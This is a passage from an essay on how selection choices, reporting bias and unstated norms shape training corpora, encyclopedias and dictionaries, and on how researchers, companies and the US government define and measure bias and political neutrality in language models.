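This evidence applies only partly to language models, because pretraining needs no labels. For plain text, the judgements come in through the choice of sources and filters. Gururangan and colleagues argued in 2022 that treating any text as high quality involves a language ideology, a set of beliefs about whose language is good.

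Some criteria, though, don't depend on a view about what is worth recording. Kandpal and colleagues chose text for the Common Pile by its licence. A data scientist quoted by Paullada and colleagues had a simpler rule: "if it is available to us, we ingest it". Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, add that such choices usually depend on an organisation's time, budget and revenue plans, and are rarely one person's decision.

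The third step therefore needs to make a weaker claim, that selection criteria either express judgements about worth and normality or have the same effect. Selecting by licence gave Wikimedia text an unusually large share of the Common Pile, whatever Kandpal and colleagues thought of the people who wrote it. The weaker claim is enough to support the conclusion about models, but it means that a critic can't infer from a skewed corpus that anyone held a matching opinion.

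### How the usual case goes unsaid

Majority norms probably enter a corpus most often by going unstated. Linguists call an expression "marked" when it has an extra element that distinguishes it from the ordinary form, such as "male" in "male nurse". The plain word "nurse" is unmarked, and readers assume the usual case.

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. The phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. A program that extracted general facts from text found 934,721 mentions of people having eyes and only 1,568 of people having a spleen.

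Their crash figures show how large the distortion can get. The last column below is the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so only the contrast between the rows is informative. A plane crash got roughly 18,000 times as much attention as a car crash.

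Gordon and Van Durme trace reporting bias to two habits of considerate speakers. One is following the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People don't mention "the man with two legs" because listeners would already assume he has two legs. The other is talking about what interests people. The bias also varies by genre, and they expect an encyclopedia to report events at different rates from a novel.

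Suppose a corpus mentions 10,000 nurses, of whom 9,000 are women and 1,000 are men. Writers often specify that a nurse is male but seldom that a nurse is female, because readers already assume it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a nurse | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with the sex stated | 0.2% | 18% |
| "female nurse" / "male nurse" | 18 | 180 |
| Plain "nurse" | 8,982 | 820 |
| Plain "nurse", then "she" / "he" | 4,491 | 410 |

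The last row assumes that a pronoun follows half of the plain mentions. "Male nurse" appears ten times as often as "female nurse" although there are nine times as many women, so anyone who took the two phrases as a headcount would be wrong by a factor of 90. In general,

count of "male nurse" / count of "female nurse" = (men × share marked) / (women × share marked)

In this example, the ratio is (1,000 × 0.18) / (9,000 × 0.002) = 10. It reflects both how many male nurses there are and how surprising writers expect readers to find them.

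A model trained on this corpus learns both patterns. When it fills the gap in "a ___ nurse" with a word for the nurse's sex, it is ten times as likely to choose "male" as "female". After a plain "nurse", it is about eleven times as likely to choose "she" as "he". Together, these predictions make women the default and men the exception that needs a label. No writer has insulted anyone or given an opinion about who should become a nurse, so a toxicity filter would delete nothing. Cutting "male" from all 180 phrases would remove the label, but the pronouns would still make women the default.

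Translation makes such defaults visible. Waseem and colleagues give the example of the English words "doctor" and "nurse", which don't specify sex. German usually requires a choice, and translation programs have tended to turn "doctor" into *Arzt*, a male doctor, and "nurse" into *Krankenschwester*, a female nurse. Either translation may be right for a particular person, but nothing in the English sentence justified the program's choice.

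### Whether models reproduce what writers leave out

The fourth step, that models reproduce these judgements as defaults, is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested part of it with colours. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) searched large text collections for phrases that name a colour and an object, and found that writers gave a colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. The paper also criticises an earlier study that took its correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's writers leave out the obvious too.

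Smaller models of that period, such as GPT-2, exaggerated the distortion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. They concluded that models of that size could overcome some kinds of reporting bias. Even those models, now long out of date, did more than copy which words appear next to each other.

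Gordon and Van Durme suggested how text might reveal unstated facts. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and a mention of a blue pencil hints that most pencils are some other colour. A system that learns from enough such sentences can recover part of what writers leave out.

However, *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), in discussing earlier research, describes models as overcoming reporting bias to some extent while still reflecting biases in their training text. People who depend on language for a kind of information have similar trouble. For example, blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals match the inadequate descriptions that sighted people give.

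More data doesn't help much if nearly all writers omit the same thing. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined captions used to train models that handle both images and text. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, they estimate that only 0.1 percent of captions really describe where one thing is relative to another, and 0.1 percent mention that something is absent. By comparison, 3.2 percent contain the word "black". Enlarging the models or the training data did not produce the missing skills, and neither did adding captions translated from other languages. Asking people for the information worked better. Annotators given more demanding instructions wrote two to three times as many descriptions of number and position for the same photographs.

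These results are about image captions, and text-only models have far more indirect clues to learn from. But the results support the critics on one point, that even a larger sample still reflects what people choose to mention.

Correcting for reporting bias can reinforce a social norm. A model that corrects for the overuse of "male nurse" in text will infer, accurately, that most nurses are women, but it may then be more likely to write "she" for a nurse whose sex is not stated. Whether the gain in accuracy matters more than the stronger default depends on the task, since a labour statistician needs the proportion of nurses who are women and a translator needs to know the sex of one particular nurse.

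The claim that a model reproduces the norms in its training data is also a little too strong. A corpus contains many conflicting norms, and a model can follow whichever one suits its prompt. Developers also change a model's defaults in later training. And the model learns a pattern without the reason for it. If a developer deletes text in a dialect, the model learns to write without the dialect, but it doesn't learn that anybody thought it was bad.

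### Old books as a test

People have trouble noticing norms they share. Baker suggests that a dataset may feel neutral simply because it reflects a worldview the reader is used to. Norms are easier to notice in older reference works, because their authors made many assumptions that today's readers no longer share.

The best-known case is the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, published in 1910 and 1911, which many readers regarded as the most authoritative encyclopedia in English. In the article "Negro", the anthropologist Thomas Athol Joyce stated that Black people were mentally inferior to white people, in the same matter-of-fact tone as the physical details around it. The editors also made judgements through what they left out. Marie Curie had won a Nobel Prize in 1903, but they gave her no article of her own and mentioned her in the one about her husband, Pierre. A modern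 filter might catch Joyce's sentence, but it can't detect that an article is missing.

Not everyone accepted the entry's assumptions at the time. In 1911 the anthropologist Franz Boas published *The Mind of Primitive Man*, which argued against ranking races by mental ability. So the entry passed as neutral among people who already agreed with it, or who had no say in the encyclopedia. The case makes it likely that current reference works also contain norms that their readers don't notice. It doesn't show which norms these are or whether they do comparable harm.

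*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models pick up the norms of a period. The researchers collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and sorted them by decade, with 64 to 97 in each. They then made seven versions of each of three existing models (Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B) by giving each version further training on the novels of a single decade.

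The researchers gave each version openings to complete, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". They collected 50 completions per opening, and GPT-4 sorted these by the sex, sexual orientation, race or religion of the person described. GPT-4 sorted 92 percent of 50 checked cases correctly. The table gives some results for Llama as percentages of all completions, many of which specified no group.

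| Novels from | CEO a woman | CEO a man | Woman's partner also a woman | Mathematician Black | Monument defaced by a Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8 | 60 | 2 | 28 | 22 |
| 1960s | 4 | 50 | 0 | 26 | 34 |
| 1970s | 8 | 62 | 0 | 28 | 18 |
| 1980s | 4 | 62 | 0 | 22 | 36 |
| 1990s | 12 | 36 | 6 | 28 | 26 |
| 2000s | 12 | 36 | 10 | 14 | 38 |
| 2010s | 22 | 42 | 12 | 6 | 48 |

A strength of the design is that the novels change while the model and the question stay the same, so different answers are probably due to the novels. The three models also became more alike. Averaged over the decades, each made the nurse a woman in about 70 percent of completions and the CEO a man in about half.

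The individual trends are less certain. The share of female CEOs rose from 8 to 22 percent, but with 50 completions per sample, that is a change from 4 answers to 11, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the September 11 attacks explain the increase in answers about Muslims after the 1990s, but the figure for the 1980s version was already 36 percent. They acknowledge that their results can't establish such causes.

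Some of the figures are hard to read as records of their time. The version trained on 1950s novels made the mathematician Black more often than white, by 28 percent to 20, and it is hard to believe that bestsellers of the 1950s did the same. When the researchers built word embeddings from those novels for comparison, they got none for "CEO" because the novels didn't provide the word. The 1950s version must therefore have based its CEOs on something else, perhaps the bosses in the novels or the modern text from its original training.

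The study supports the claim that training text affects a model's defaults, but it also shows that one can't infer a period's norms directly from the model's answers. The study concerns fiction, and an encyclopedia's editors might suppress some of the same patterns or preserve others for longer.

### Three meanings of "norm"

The argument is easiest to accept when "norm" is left vague. The word can refer to at least three kinds of standard, and evidence that a dataset embeds one kind is often weak evidence that it embeds another.

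| Kind of norm | What it governs | Example with nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | which expressions are ordinary or correct | writers say "nurse" for a woman and "male nurse" for a man |
| Epistemic | what counts as knowledge, and from whom | an encyclopedia takes the number of nurses from a census rather than a forum |
| Moral | how people ought to act or be treated | women should do the caring work |

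The invented corpus of 10,000 nurses contains the linguistic norm but no support for the moral one, and a writer could follow the first while campaigning against the second. A critic who infers from "the corpus embeds norms" that "the model will teach people that women should be nurses" has to show that readers or systems make the same inference.

Linguistic norms sometimes become rules about people. Miceli and colleagues describe how Facebook enforced a rule in 2015 that users must go by their real names. Its software flagged the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as false, partly because they consisted of several words or had unusual capital letters, and the company cancelled the accounts. Facebook's own system had turned the usual form of Anglo-Western names into a test of whether a person's name was real.

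Finding a norm in a dataset does not show that the norm is wrong. Bowker and Star mention that people keep medicines unsuitable for children on a higher shelf, a way of sorting the bathroom cabinet by a moral standard that hardly anyone would give up. They call the choice of categories "not bad, but dangerous", because every classification gives someone an advantage or a disadvantage and people soon stop noticing it.

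An epistemic norm can even make a corpus better. The fact-extracting program in Gordon and Van Durme's paper extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. An encyclopedia whose editors leave out the second claim, except as history, favours one standard of evidence over another, and that is a good reason to train on it.

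Whether a dataset does harm is a separate question from whether it is skewed. According to Miceli and colleagues, accurate face recognition can be dangerous in the hands of an oppressive government, and more accurate data would make it more dangerous. A skew can also be harmless, like the one that favours flowers over insects. To show that a dataset does harm, a critic has to say who it affects and how.

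### If all data are biased

One objection to the claim that all data are biased is that it doesn't help anyone choose a dataset. If Wikipedia, a hate forum and a telephone directory are all biased, learning that Wikipedia is biased doesn't help a developer decide whether to use it. Companies might also use the claim as an excuse, since nobody can blame them for failing to find unbiased data if none exists.

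Several of the critics anticipated problems with this argument. Haraway wrote in 1988 that showing bias in science had "proved too easy", and she worried that feminists had argued themselves out of any reason to learn physics. Miceli and colleagues complain that in much of the debate biases are "everywhere and nowhere", which keeps researchers pursuing a goal they know they can't reach.

Haraway replies that partial views are not all equally good. She rejects relativism, which she calls "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", as firmly as she rejects the view from nowhere. Someone who says all sources are equally biased avoids responsibility for a particular choice, much like someone who says one source has no bias. She thinks people with little power are often better placed to notice what a dominant view leaves out, but she warns that their views need critical examination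 too.

Even if every dataset embeds norms, datasets can differ in which norms they embed and how strongly, so it is still useful to know what a particular dataset embeds. The general claim doesn't count against Wikipedia in particular, and a critic who wants to make that case needs evidence about Wikipedia itself.

Miceli and colleagues respond by dropping "bias" as the main question. The usual definition treats bias as a distortion measurable against reference data, and they object that no data contain an absolute truth to serve as the reference. They would rather ask about power, including who owns a dataset, who labelled it and under what conditions, and whose worldview it imposes on others. In the Facebook case, adding Indigenous names to the training data would have treated the problem as a gap in the sample. Asking about power means asking who decides what a real name is, and whether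 the company needed a real-name policy at all.

These questions do distinguish between datasets, since the answers differ for a volunteer encyclopedia and a company's private archive. But a developer can't learn from them how often a model trained on either will call a nurse "she". That requires choosing a standard and counting. Other researchers keep the word "bias" but require whoever uses it to name the standard.

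Miceli and colleagues rely on such counts themselves, citing Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were up to 44 times as likely to misclassify darker-skinned women as they were to misclassify lighter-skinned men. The result compares error rates between groups, so it is informative even if no collection of faces is neutral. It doesn't settle whether people whom the police already watch too closely would be better off if the programs recognised them more reliably, a question Miceli and colleagues go on to ask.

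## The view that neutrality is relative to a stated standard

A third view keeps the word "bias" but holds that "unbiased" is incomplete without a stated standard, just as "nearby" is incomplete without a place. The standard might be today's workforce, an even split between men and women, or what the law allows. Once someone picks a standard, they can measure how far a dictionary, an encyclopedia and a web crawl each depart from it, and rank the three.

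On this view, defenders and critics of reference works can both be right, because Wikipedia may meet one standard of neutrality better than a web forum does and another less well.

### Bias as departure from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly defends a version of this idea in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), arguing that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A critical review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* discusses his main examples. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, which lands heads half the time. A biased referee departs from the norm of impartiality by favouring one team. The departure has to be systematic, so a referee who makes random mistakes is incompetent but not biased.

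Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", as in a biased referee, from an innocuous one, as in a biased coin. Berker (2025) argues in *Comments on Kelly* against positing the innocuous sense. If Kelly is right, a researcher can call a corpus biased without blaming anyone for it.

A biased process can also produce an unbiased outcome. Another review of the book, in Public Discourse (2023), gives the example of a city that happens to match the population of the United States perfectly. Surveying only that city would be a biased process, but the result would be unbiased. A fair process can likewise produce a misleading result. Wikipedia's defenders mostly point to its process, while its critics mostly measure its output, so evidence for one side often has no bearing on the other side's claim.

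The *Notre Dame* reviewer thinks Kelly's definition covers too much. One of the reviewer's examples is a basketball referee who always misjudges one kind of foul, but does so equally often for both teams. That referee departs systematically from the rules, yet seems incompetent rather than biased. Another example is people long ago who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, which was false but fitted the evidence they had. Kelly counts such cases as bias because the belief departs from the truth, whereas the reviewer thinks the real norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence.

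This disagreement also applies to language models, because pretraining rewards a model for fitting its corpus. A model that exactly reproduces a lopsided corpus is unbiased if the standard is fit to the evidence, but biased if the standard is truth.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias more loosely, as deviation from any standard, and classify biases by the kind of standard. An estimate is statistically biased if it deviates from, say, the true value in a population. A judgement is morally biased if it deviates from a moral norm, and legally biased if it deviates from what the law permits.

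The same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. Danks and London cite American figures in which women were 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages differ from women's share of the population. Whether either profession is morally biased depends on a moral standard and on how people enter the profession. Danks and London add that the gap in aerospace engineering may be better evidence of discrimination than the gap in speech and language pathology, given the history of workplace discrimination against women.

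Their other examples show how standards conflict:

- A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may have no statistical bias as a model of driving in Pittsburgh, but a large one as a model of driving across the United States.
- A program that allocates health care will affect who is healthy in future. Its developers might deliberately train it on data that differ from current statistics, so that it doesn't preserve an injustice.
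- The law may forbid a program to use some personal characteristic that does help it predict. A program that uses the characteristic has a legal bias, and one that ignores it has a statistical bias.

In the last case, no program can be unbiased by every standard, and Danks and London doubt that "unbiased" still has a clear meaning. They conclude that an accusation of bias without a stated standard is uninformative. A merely statistical skew may still matter, however. *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* (Stinson 2022) also separates several meanings of "bias", and argues that morally important biases can result from statistical ones.

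### One set of sentences and three standards

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 sentences about doctors that reveal the doctor's sex, and 400 of them are about women. Suppose also that women are 40 percent of doctors today and 10 percent of all the doctors in the historical record. (All these figures are invented.) The bias is a simple difference:

bias = share of women in the corpus − share of women under the standard

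The bias is 40 − 40 = 0 when measured against today's workforce, so the corpus is accurate by that standard. It is 40 − 50 = −10 when measured against equal representation, a skew toward men, and 40 − 10 = +30 when measured against the historical record, a skew toward women.

The next table adds two corpora. One is an encyclopedia whose biographies cover doctors of every period. The other comes from counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of every sentence with words such as "he" and "she" swapped. Doing this to the original 1,000 sentences gives 1,000 women in 2,000 sentences.

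| Corpus | Share of women | Bias against today's workforce (40%) | Bias against equal representation (50%) | Bias against the historical record (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current news | 40% | 0 | −10 | +30 |
| Encyclopedia | 15% | −25 | −35 | +5 |
| News with swapped copies | 50% | +10 | 0 | +40 |

Each of the three corpora is the least biased by one of the standards. The encyclopedia is the least biased as a record of history and the most biased by each of the other two standards. Whether it is less biased than the news therefore has a definite answer only once someone chooses a standard.

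No corpus can score zero in all three columns, because its share of women is a single number and can't equal 10, 40 and 50 at once. More generally, for a corpus with share c and two standards a and b,

|c − a| + |c − b| ≥ |a − b|

Equal representation and the historical record are 40 percentage points apart, so any corpus's deviations from the two standards add up to at least 40 points. A compromise of 30 percent would be 20 points from each and 10 points from today's workforce, so it would be biased by all three standards.

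Some apparent conflicts disappear if the standards apply to different sentences. Suppose 500 sentences are about doctors in the past, 10 percent of whom are women, and 500 are about doctors now, 40 percent of whom are women, and both shares are accurate for their period. A model that uses dates could learn both figures, even though the pooled share is 25 percent. But matching today's workforce still conflicts with representing women and men equally, since both standards apply to the same present-day sentences.

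Ranking corpora also requires a rule for combining errors. Suppose one corpus is 10 points off for doctors and right for nurses, while another is 4 points off for doctors and 8 points off for nurses. The first has the smaller average error (5 points against 6), but the second has the smaller maximum error (8 points against 10). So naming only "today's workforce" as the standard may not be enough to rank the two.

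### When a description is the wrong standard

Accuracy seems to be the standard that suits reference works best, but it may not be the safest one for models that developers use to apply rules, for instance to decide whether a comment breaks a forum's code of conduct. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether factual descriptions are good training data for such decisions.

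The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. According to the University of Toronto's summary of the study, the rule about dogs concerned those that were large, badly groomed or aggressive.

For each code, the researchers took 2,000 photographs or short texts from existing datasets. Twenty paid workers who had not seen the rule answered whether each of the three features was present in each item. If a worker found any of them, the researchers counted the item as a violation. Another 20 workers saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

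The two procedures should logically give the same result, but in all four settings the descriptions implied more violations than the direct judgements did. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 37.8 percent of the meals but only 3.5 percent of the comments.

Part of the gap could arise because errors accumulate across features. If a worker wrongly ticks each of three features 10 percent of the time, at least one gets a wrong tick about 27 percent of the time. That can't explain the whole gap, because workers who only described an item also reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often. Telling these workers what the description was for did not remove the gap.

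Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule has been violated, because a wrong judgement, unlike a wrong description, may harm someone.

The researchers then trained models on both kinds of label and tested them against direct judgements. Models trained on descriptions were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as if the researchers had randomly corrupted 20 to 40 percent of the labels, or thrown away 50 to 95 percent of the data. On the forum comments, training a small model on direct judgements instead of descriptions improved its accuracy by 5.54 percent, while replacing it with a much larger model trained on descriptions improved accuracy by only 2.12 percent.

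The study trained small models on labels, and its workers all came from one online platform, so it gives no estimate of what a large model learns from encyclopedic prose. It does show that descriptions that look accurate can be systematically wrong when the task is to judge. But this conclusion depends on the standard Balagopalan and colleagues use, which treats direct human judgement as the correct answer. They call it an open question whether people should establish the facts first and then apply the rule. Someone who thinks they should would say the direct judgements were too lenient.

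### Attempts to measure political neutrality

There is no census figure to use as the standard for political neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that nobody can fully achieve it, because moderate views are also a political position, staying silent tends to help whichever side is stronger, and a commitment to neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject.

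It is also unclear which aspect of an action should be neutral. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the philosopher John Rawls's argument that an action can't be neutral in procedure, aim and effect all at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. For example, a school that aims to favour no way of life will still make some more popular than others.

Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it.

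| Level | Technique | What the system does | A cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | declines to answer | users may miss information they need |
| One answer | Avoidance | gives related facts only | a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | presents all reasonable views | someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | labels a slanted answer as slanted | the slant remains |
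| One system | Uniform neutrality | treats all users and similar topics alike | users get no personalised advice |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | mirrors each user's leaning | it may reinforce that leaning |
| One system | System transparency | comes with a public account of its leanings | it may still sway users who know about them |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | competes with systems that lean other ways | users get contradictory answers |

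Some of these techniques are incompatible. Uniform neutrality gives a liberal and a conservative who ask the same question roughly the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives them different ones. A developer who promises "a neutral model" without naming a technique could mean either.

Fisher and colleagues tested then-current models against a desired behaviour for each type of question, and they describe their choices of behaviour as subjective. For opinion questions, they wanted models to give several views or label their slant. GPT-4o gave several views 99.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without labelling it in about 21 percent of its answers. For questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short by giving several views 68.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also classified the answers and agreed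 with human annotators in 75 percent of checked cases, which is a reason for caution about its own high scores.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses as its standard the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI counts five things as political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering legitimate viewpoints unevenly, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, include refusal among their routes to neutrality.

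The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic phrased in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models of 2025 scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. The models strayed furthest from the standard when answering charged liberal questions.

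OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even these did not score zero. The company stated its standard clearly enough to rank its models, but it left open which viewpoints are "legitimate", and a grader needs to know this to penalise uneven coverage of them.

Symmetry, or treating like cases alike, avoids some of that difficulty. Anthropic uses paired prompts to test its Claude models for what it calls even-handedness. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to international conflicts. They wrote 61 hypothetical scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, then swapped the countries' names without changing any other facts. For example, Russia might attack Ukraine in one version and Ukraine might attack Russia in the other. An even-handed model should give equivalent legal analyses of both.

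A judge model scored the difference between the paired answers from 0 to 15. Because two long answers always differ somewhat, Abboud and colleagues also tested fictional countries and real ones with no recent conflict between them. All seven models were less consistent about countries in conflict or political tension than about these controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

This design tests symmetry, so it doesn't require deciding which country is right. But a model that got the law wrong in the same way for every country would receive a perfect score, so the design can't replace a test of accuracy.

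### Neutrality in US government contracts

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July, sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

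The first principle sets a standard that people can check, at least for simple facts. The order cites, as an example, a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures, which is an error by the historical record. The second principle names one ideology to avoid, DEI. The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI but gives no baseline for judging it. Suppose a model makes half of its fictional doctors women when the real share is 40 percent. Whether that is manipulation depends on whether the baseline is the workforce, the training text or an even split.

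The ban on partisan judgements covers only those that developers intentionally build in, so it doesn't clearly apply to a slant that a model picks up from its training text. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's specifications or test results. That part of the order comes close to the third view, since it lets a vendor state its standard.

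In December, Russell Vought (2025), head of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He repeated the two principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (Axios, 2025) reports that the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order, although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said that the order was mainly aimed at DEI.

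Under the guidance, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias tests. Vought did not require a test or set a passing score. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires two years after it was issued unless the office extends it.

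The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then drafted a contract clause. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, the reporter K. Sophie Will (2026) described objections from companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia. The "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that this term has mostly disappeared from the final version, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models give factual answers and prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

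The government may still run automated tests for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that formal rulemaking will follow.

The order still applies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Defense Department called compliance with the order mandatory in a memo of October 20 and gave officials contract templates that they can adapt to each purchase. So a vendor can learn which documents to submit, but not what score on which test would count as neutral.

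### Who chooses the standard

Critics of the third view reply that naming a standard only shifts the dispute to who chooses it. OpenAI judged its own models by a standard it wrote, using its own questions, reference answers and grading instructions. In federal purchasing, the government decides what counts as unsolicited ideology. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" listing a model's leanings, but leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what goes on it. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgements about rule violations to vary between groups and cultures, so the choice of judges affects which answers count as correct.

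A badly chosen standard can also hide bias. If a developer measures bias as distance from Wikipedia, Wikipedia's own bias counts as zero. On Kelly's account, an objectionable bias has to depart from a genuine norm, and calling something a norm doesn't make it one. This gives some protection against badly chosen standards, but people who disagree about politics often disagree about which norms are genuine. Kelly also discusses the "bias blind spot", the tendency to notice other people's biases and miss one's own.

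Supporters of the third view can accept most of this. Stating a standard doesn't justify it, but it gives opponents a specific claim to dispute. A critic can object to "40 percent, because that is the share in today's workforce" much more easily than to "unbiased".

Defenders of reference works object that some standards are not a matter of choice. A factual error makes a text worse for almost any purpose. People with opposing politics can sometimes agree about slant as well. In a Stanford study described by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics, and more users trusted the answers when the researchers prompted the models to be neutral. This agreement is evidence that American users share a standard, although a shared perception can still be mistaken.

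Factual accuracy is the defenders' best example, but it applies only to individual sentences. Every statement in the invented encyclopedia where 15 percent of the doctors are women could be true, so accuracy can't determine which doctors deserve an article.

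## Whose norms dictionaries record

A dictionary, like an encyclopedia, can be accurate in every entry and still favour some people's standards over others'. Its editors report how people use words, but they also choose whose writing to read, how to divide a word's meanings, and which sentences to print as examples. Evidence limits some of these choices much more than others.

### How editors make an entry

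Editors start by collecting citations, which are examples of a word in use, each with its source. According to *How a Word Gets Into the Dictionary*, by the American publisher Merriam-Webster, its editors look for everyday vocabulary in publications with a wide national readership and for specialist words in medical, industry and technology journals. They generally want many citations from varied sources over several years, so that they don't enter a word that soon drops out of use. In HuffPost's *Here's What It's Like To Actually Edit The Dictionary*, Merriam-Webster editor Peter Sokolowski adds that people must use the word to mean something, which rules out "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious".

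Citations can prove that people use a word, but not that the editors read widely enough. Williams (2023), in *Women's Words and the Words of Women in the Oxford English Dictionary*, points out that the first edition of the Oxford English Dictionary (OED), completed in 1928, took its evidence from printed texts, which excluded words that people only spoke. Its editors also left out some widely known words. Examining the OED's *Sex and gender (initial notes & references)*, a page from a research project on the dictionary, lists "condom" among the omissions. The OED added "homosexual" in a supplement of 1933, but did not add the sexual sense of "lesbian" until the supplement of 1972–86.

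Next, an editor sorts the citations into senses. Their contexts show how the uses differ, but the editor has to decide how big a difference makes a new sense. Nearly everyone would separate running a race from running a company, but it is less obvious whether running a company and running a campaign are different senses.

For each sense of a word, the editor writes a definition that should fit every case and exclude everything else. A single counterexample can prove a definition too narrow. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) describes a method that uses dictionary definitions to infer whether a word refers to only one sex. The method classed "crew" as masculine because the WordNet database describes a rowing crew in male terms. Women row too, so WordNet's editors could have written "people". WordNet also defines "homemaker" as a wife.

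A definition that fits its citations can also be one-sided if the citations are. The first edition of the OED defined one sense of "sisterhood" as a number of women with a common aim or calling, "often in a bad sense". Williams notes that nearly all the supporting quotations came from men who disapproved of the women in question. The editors removed the negative slant in 2018.

Editors have the most freedom when they choose examples. A common word may have thousands of citations, and many of them will be short, clear and typical enough to print.

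Finally, the editor adds labels. "Offensive" and "nonstandard" warn readers how other people may react to a word, so the editor has to judge whose reaction counts. Merriam-Webster enters "irregardless" because people use it, but advises readers to use "regardless" instead. Editors can also be inconsistent with labels that assign a word to a field of knowledge. Williams found 96 terms in the OED's second supplement with quotations from a 1966 dictionary of hairdressing and wigmaking, and the editors had labelled only one of them as a hairdressing term. When they quoted from six well-known books on heraldry, they added a heraldry label more than 60 percent of the time.

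### Reporting usage without endorsing it

Lexicographers usually defend their entries by appealing to descriptivism, the principle that a dictionary records how people use words, not how they should use them. Oxford Languages, the dictionary division of Oxford University Press, compares a dictionary to a map, which shows the shape of the land but gives no directions. On this view, an offensive word in wide use belongs in the dictionary, labeled as offensive. Someone who finds a slur in an old novel needs to learn what it means and that it is a slur, and deleting the entry would not stop people from using the word.

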